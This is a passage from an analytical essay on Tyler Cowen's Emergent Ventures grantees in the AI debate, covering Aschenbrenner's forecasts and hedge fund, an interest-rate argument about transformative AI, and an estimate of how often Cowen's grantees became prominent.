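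He also predicted that the American government would take charge of building AGI by 2027 or 2028, in something like the Manhattan Project. This forecast has the least support so far of any he made. Anthropic, one of the leading laboratories, went public in 2026. A government could still take over or direct a listed company, but it would have to deal with many more shareholders.

### Readers, investors and critics

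The essay spread far beyond the people who usually read about AI risk. Fortune reported that founders, investors, policymakers and security officials shared it, and that Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, praised it online. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, thought a general or security official might read it and decide to act. There is little evidence that anyone in government did, since Fortune named no decision that the essay had changed. There is much clearer evidence that it influenced investors, who gave Aschenbrenner money.

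Several people in the field told Fortune that little in the essay was new. One specialist in AI governance called it a well-packaged version of what was already common wisdom inside the leading laboratories. Aschenbrenner himself had written that perhaps a few hundred people, mostly in San Francisco, could see what was coming. The criticism makes him less remarkable as a forecaster, but it does little to reduce his influence, since officials and investors can't act on opinions they never hear.

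Some safety researchers thought he had sold out by turning their warnings into an argument for investment and national rivalry. His 2023 posts weaken that accusation, because he was already recommending alignment as a way to make money and beat China a year before he had a fund. Others objected that influential people create a race to AGI by announcing one. Aaronson feared that officials and investors who wanted to speed up AI would use the essay whatever its author believed. This objection is weaker if officials would have treated AI as a contest with China anyway, in which case Aschenbrenner's demands for better security probably helped. If they were undecided, he may have pushed them towards a race, which his earlier model leaves out.

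### The hedge fund

In the essay, Aschenbrenner recalled seeing the pandemic coming in early 2020 and betting that the stock market would fall. When he published the essay, he also launched a hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP, to make a similar bet on AGI. Aschenbrenner names the brothers Patrick and John Collison, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross as its first major investors. Patrick Collison had worked closely with Cowen on Fast Grants, as had Gross on *Talent*. Fortune reported that Collison had met Aschenbrenner at a dinner in 2021, but did not say that Cowen had arranged it.

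The fund bought shares in companies that supply AI with chips, electricity and data centres, and bet against industries that might fall behind. It gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025 and by then managed more than $1.5 billion. A year later it had well over $20 billion, according to *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026). It had bought much of its stock portfolio with money borrowed from banks.

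AI shares fell sharply in July 2026, and the banks demanded cash. The fund lost 67% that month and had to unwind most of a $16 billion portfolio, as Dunya News' *Citadel steps in to rescue AI-focused hedge fund after massive losses* (2026) reported. Citadel, a much larger investment firm, bought the part the fund had financed with loans. "We let you down," Aschenbrenner wrote to his investors.

The fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year at the end of September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026). At those rates, $100 invested at the start of the year had grown to about $540 by the end of June and shrunk to $188.50 by the end of September.

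Those results do not include the autumn, when AI shares fell again. The fund may have avoided some of the losses. Beren (2026) found in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter* that the fund's reported holdings dropped from $20.24 billion in June to $1.58 billion in September. It sold all its shares in the data-centre company CoreWeave, which fell 19% in the month before the filing became public. But these filings leave out cash, private investments and bets on falling prices. They also count options, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, as if the fund owned the shares. About $1 billion of the $1.58 billion was in options, so the filing doesn't show how large the fund is or how much it could lose. After Anthropic's listing, about 30% of the portfolio was in private companies.

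The fund's gains and losses are weak evidence about whether AGI will arrive in 2027. The fund makes money when companies spend heavily on chips and power, and they may do so for years without building AGI. Some of its success had other causes. In early 2025 it held options on Intel shares worth about $459 million, and Intel's price rose after the American government and Nvidia invested in the company. Debt distorted the fund's record in both directions by multiplying the gains and then forcing it to sell at low prices. Many of the shares soon recovered. Micron, a memory chip maker whose shares the fund also sold, reported revenue of $54.23 billion for the quarter that included July, nearly five times as much as a year earlier.

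## Other grantees in the AI debate, and how large a share they are

Patel and Aschenbrenner are the best-known grantees in the AI debate, but Cowen funded at least five others before ChatGPT made the subject popular. They are the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, and three young academics, Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish, who later co-wrote an essay on AI and interest rates. Of the five grant notices, only Hobbhahn's mentioned AI.

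### A blogger and a safety researcher

In March 2022 Cowen announced a grant for Mowshowitz in the Marginal Revolution post *Emergent Ventures winners, eighteenth cohort*, to develop his career as "idea generator and public intellectual". Mowshowitz already had a large audience for his weekly posts on Covid-19, and had been a professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, with a place in its Hall of Fame. In early 2023 he began using the same weekly format to cover AI. He collects the week's papers, product releases and arguments, quotes them at length and says where he thinks they go wrong.

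Cowen described the role Mowshowitz went on to fill, but not the subject he would cover. Cowen's timing is less impressive, because Mowshowitz already had thousands of readers.

Hobbhahn was in the next cohort, a month later, along with Patel. His grant was for "AI safety and for writings on many other topics as well", according to Marginal Revolution. He was a doctoral student in machine learning at Tübingen in Germany and had just co-written a study of how quickly the computing power used to train AI was growing, so specialists had noticed him, but he had no large audience or institution behind him. In 2023 he co-founded Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive the people who use and train them.

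Of all the early grants, Hobbhahn's has the closest match between Cowen's stated reason and the later work.

### Interest rates as a forecast of AGI

Cowen funded Chow, Mazlish and Halperin separately in 2021. Marginal Revolution described Chow, in the 13th cohort, as a Cambridge student of economics and monetary policy. Mazlish, in the 14th, was a recent philosophy graduate who received money for travel and career development. Halperin, in the 16th, was a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Marginal Revolution described his grant as support for his writing and general career development.

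In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published an essay arguing that the bond market did not expect AI to transform the world soon. They started from the real interest rate, which is what a lender earns after inflation. A standard formula in economics relates it to what people expect of the future:

real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of death + (aversion to uneven consumption × growth)

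Impatience is how much people prefer a pleasure now to the same pleasure next year. Aversion to uneven consumption is how much they dislike being poor in some years and rich in others. People who expect to be far richer or dead soon have little reason to save. In either case, fewer people lend and more want to borrow, so the interest rate rises.

Suppose impatience is 1%, aversion is 1, growth is 2% a year and the risk of death is negligible. The formula gives a real interest rate of 3%. If AI raises growth to 30%, the rate becomes 31%. If growth stays at 2% but people see a 10% chance each year that AI will kill everyone, the rate is about 13%. Growth of 12% without that risk would also give about 13%, so we could infer from a high rate that investors expected something enormous, but not whether they expected it to be good.

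The essay then estimated what rates would be if investors believed a well-known forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who researches when transformative AI might arrive. She put the yearly chance at 2% until 2030, rising to 4% after 2036. The authors assumed that such AI would cause extinction in 15% of cases and 30% growth in the rest. Their model put the 30-year real rate at 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if nobody expected transformative AI. An even chance of transformative AI by 2027 would have added 13 percentage points. The actual rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%.

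They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive. Anyone who believed the second could bet against government bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Aschenbrenner, whom they thanked for his comments, later took that view and built a fund on it, though he mostly bought shares.

Cowen promoted the essay in Marginal Revolution's *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023) and called all three authors favourite thinkers. The authors acknowledged that they were violating his maxim that "all propositions about real interest rates are wrong". That September the essay won one of two first prizes, worth $50,000, in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135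 submissions. He added that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries and sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected.

### Objections and later evidence

The main objection is that investors who expect AGI soon may have no good way to profit from low rates. A bet against bonds ties up money until rates rise. If that happens only when AGI arrives, the winner will be either dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. A sensible investor who expects AGI soon would spend more now, but no single person can spend enough to move the bond market.

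The authors' partial answer was that the bet pays off if other investors change their minds before AGI arrives, even if only by a few years. It fails if AGI comes too suddenly for the market to react, or if rates fall first and the investor runs out of money. Aschenbrenner's losses in July 2026 show that the last danger is real even for someone whose forecasts are holding up well.

Inequality is another difficulty, because if AI enriches only the people who own shares in it, everyone else may expect to be poorer and save more. Chow and his co-authors replied that rich people have more influence on asset prices, so their wish to spend early would outweigh this saving. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises a model by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% but the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly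 zero, while the extra return on shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found that expecting such AI would raise rates substantially. Since reasonable models can produce either result, a low interest rate is weak evidence on its own about whether investors expect transformative AI.

The data have not settled the question either. In a later version of their argument, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish added evidence from inflation-linked bonds and from surveys in 89 countries that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates. But expected growth was nowhere near 30% in any of those countries, so the evidence covers only ordinary growth rates.

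The 30-year real interest rate had reached 2.75% by March 2026, when Halperin discussed it in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). It was at its highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He attributed most of the rise since the pandemic to central banks' fight against inflation, and thought borrowing to build data centres was probably adding to it. He still believed markets were ruling out an economic explosion in the next five or ten years, though he considered one quite possible in the longer run.

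*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) looks at shorter movements in American bond yields, around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around these releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The drop was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their predicted date for AGI closer.

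Investors in government bonds seem to care about AI, but yields fell, whereas the 2023 essay predicts a rise. In the simple model, the fall means investors came to expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, which is an odd response to faster AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi list other possible explanations, including Maresca's and the idea that AI will improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. They say they can't tell from their data which is right.

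Low rates are therefore weaker evidence against AGI than they seemed in 2023. They were also never quite a forecast of AGI, because the essay was about AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The follow-up paper defined this as growth of more than 30% a year or human extinction. AI could match the best researchers without causing either. If Cowen is right about slow institutions, the growth forecast implied by bond prices could be correct even if Patel is right about AI research.

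Besides Aschenbrenner, the essay thanked Pradyumna Prasad and Tejas Subramaniam, who had also won grants from Cowen, and the later version thanked Cowen himself. The programme may have brought some of these people together. But Halperin says economics blogs drew him into the subject, and readers of those blogs tended to find each other without the programme's help.

### Two later grants

Cowen funded two better-known AI projects in March 2025. Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, 41st cohort* lists Jaime Sevilla and Epoch AI, for "AI safety and measurement", and Greg Kamradt and the ARC Prize, for "measuring AI progress".

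Both descriptions are accurate, and neither required much foresight. Epoch AI, which Sevilla directs, had been publishing widely cited data on computing power and AI models since 2022. Sevilla was also one of Hobbhahn's co-authors on the study of computing power, and Cowen funded him three years after funding Hobbhahn. The ARC Prize offers money for solving puzzles that are easy for people but hard for AI. OpenAI had already advertised o3's score on the prize's test in December 2024. The grants may have been useful, but Cowen was supporting established projects in a field that was already drawing wide attention.

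By then, an interest in AI also no longer set applicants apart. Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, 58th cohort* (2026) lists a study of British regulation using AI, a 17-year-old working on AI and data, and an economist who wants to see what happens if he "just lets AI run". A count of early picks should therefore stop before ChatGPT's release. April 2022 is a reasonable cutoff because Cowen opened his separate AI fund that month.

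### Counting the grantees

Emergent Atlas, the unofficial directory, has 194 entries for the first 19 numbered cohorts of the main programme, which run from 2018 to April 2022. Cowen's notices for 15 of those cohorts list 154 winners, the same number as the directory lists for those 15. The 40 entries for the other four cohorts come from the directory alone.

The total needs a few corrections. At least three winners appear twice, and Cowen withheld the name of one person in the eighth cohort because of that person's job. The directory's numbered cohorts also leave out the special tranche for progress studies, which included Aschenbrenner. Adding that tranche and removing the repeats should give roughly 200.

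The number of grantees who became prominent depends on what counts as prominent. Patel, Aschenbrenner, Mowshowitz and Hobbhahn qualify by any sensible definition, since each has had a continuing role in the debate. Halperin, Chow and Mazlish qualify if it is enough to have produced one piece of work that other researchers respond to.

A looser definition would add people who work on AI as one subject among several. Jordan Schneider won a grant in 2019 for a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, according to Marginal Revolution's *The third cohort of Emergent Ventures recipients* (2019), and he now often covers AI and chips. Gavin Leech, a doctoral student in AI when Cowen funded him in 2021, later worked with Patel on *The Scaling Era*. Matt Clancy, who writes about research on innovation, has publicly debated whether AI will cause explosive growth. Caleb Watney and Alec Stapp, who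 share one entry, founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that works on AI policy among other things.

| Definition of prominence | Grantees | Entries | Share of about 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: a continuing role in the AI debate | Patel, Aschenbrenner, Mowshowitz, Hobbhahn | 4 | 2% |
| Medium: researchers or others respond to their work on AI | Also Halperin, Chow, Mazlish | 7 | 3.5% |
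| Loose: AI is one important subject among several | Also Schneider, Leech, Clancy, Watney and Stapp | 11 | 5.5% |

The true shares may be lower. In May 2021 George Mason University reported more than 200 funded projects, but the numbered cohorts contain only 165 entries up to the end of that year. Most of the difference is probably Indian grants and Covid-19 prizes. If a full count up to April 2022 came to 300, the strict rate would fall to 1.3%.

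### Choosing the winners afterwards

These rates depend heavily on when the count stops. Mowshowitz, Hobbhahn and Patel appear in the last two cohorts, which have 29 entries in total. Stopping at the end of 2021 would leave Aschenbrenner as the only strict case among about 170 grantees, or 0.6%. Counting only the last two cohorts would give 10%. With so few successes, anyone who chooses the period after seeing the results can make Cowen's record look ordinary or brilliant.

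The choice of field causes the same problem, since people ask about AI grantees because AI became important. Four of the early grants mentioned nuclear fusion, including two in Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures, fourth cohort of award recipients* (2019). If fusion had boomed instead, admirers would now point to those grants. Cowen also funded several people outside the table's three groups to work directly on AI. In 2019, for example, he backed Mehdi Nayebpour's work on what happens if the law requires an explanation of an AI's decision, a question that legislators later took up.

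Cowen's applicants were more likely than most people to join the AI debate anyway, so a share of 2% would be less remarkable for them than for 200 people drawn at random from the public. He told the American Economic Association that the programme doesn't advertise, to avoid too many applications, so most applicants must hear of it from his blog, his podcast or an earlier winner.

The medium definition gives five successes, counting the interest-rate essay as one because its three authors became prominent together. By a rough calculation, if 1% of similar people would have become prominent without Cowen's help, chance alone would produce five or more among 200 only about one time in 19. That would suggest that Cowen has real skill or that his grants help. If the figure is 2%, chance would do so more than a third of the time, and five successes would be unremarkable. The public notices name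 only the winners, so nobody can tell from them which figure is closer.

Cowen sends many proposals to outside reviewers, so he could help answer the question by giving a researcher the names of rejected applicants whom those reviewers rated highly. The researcher could then count how many of them entered the AI debate, using a definition and a cut-off date fixed in advance.
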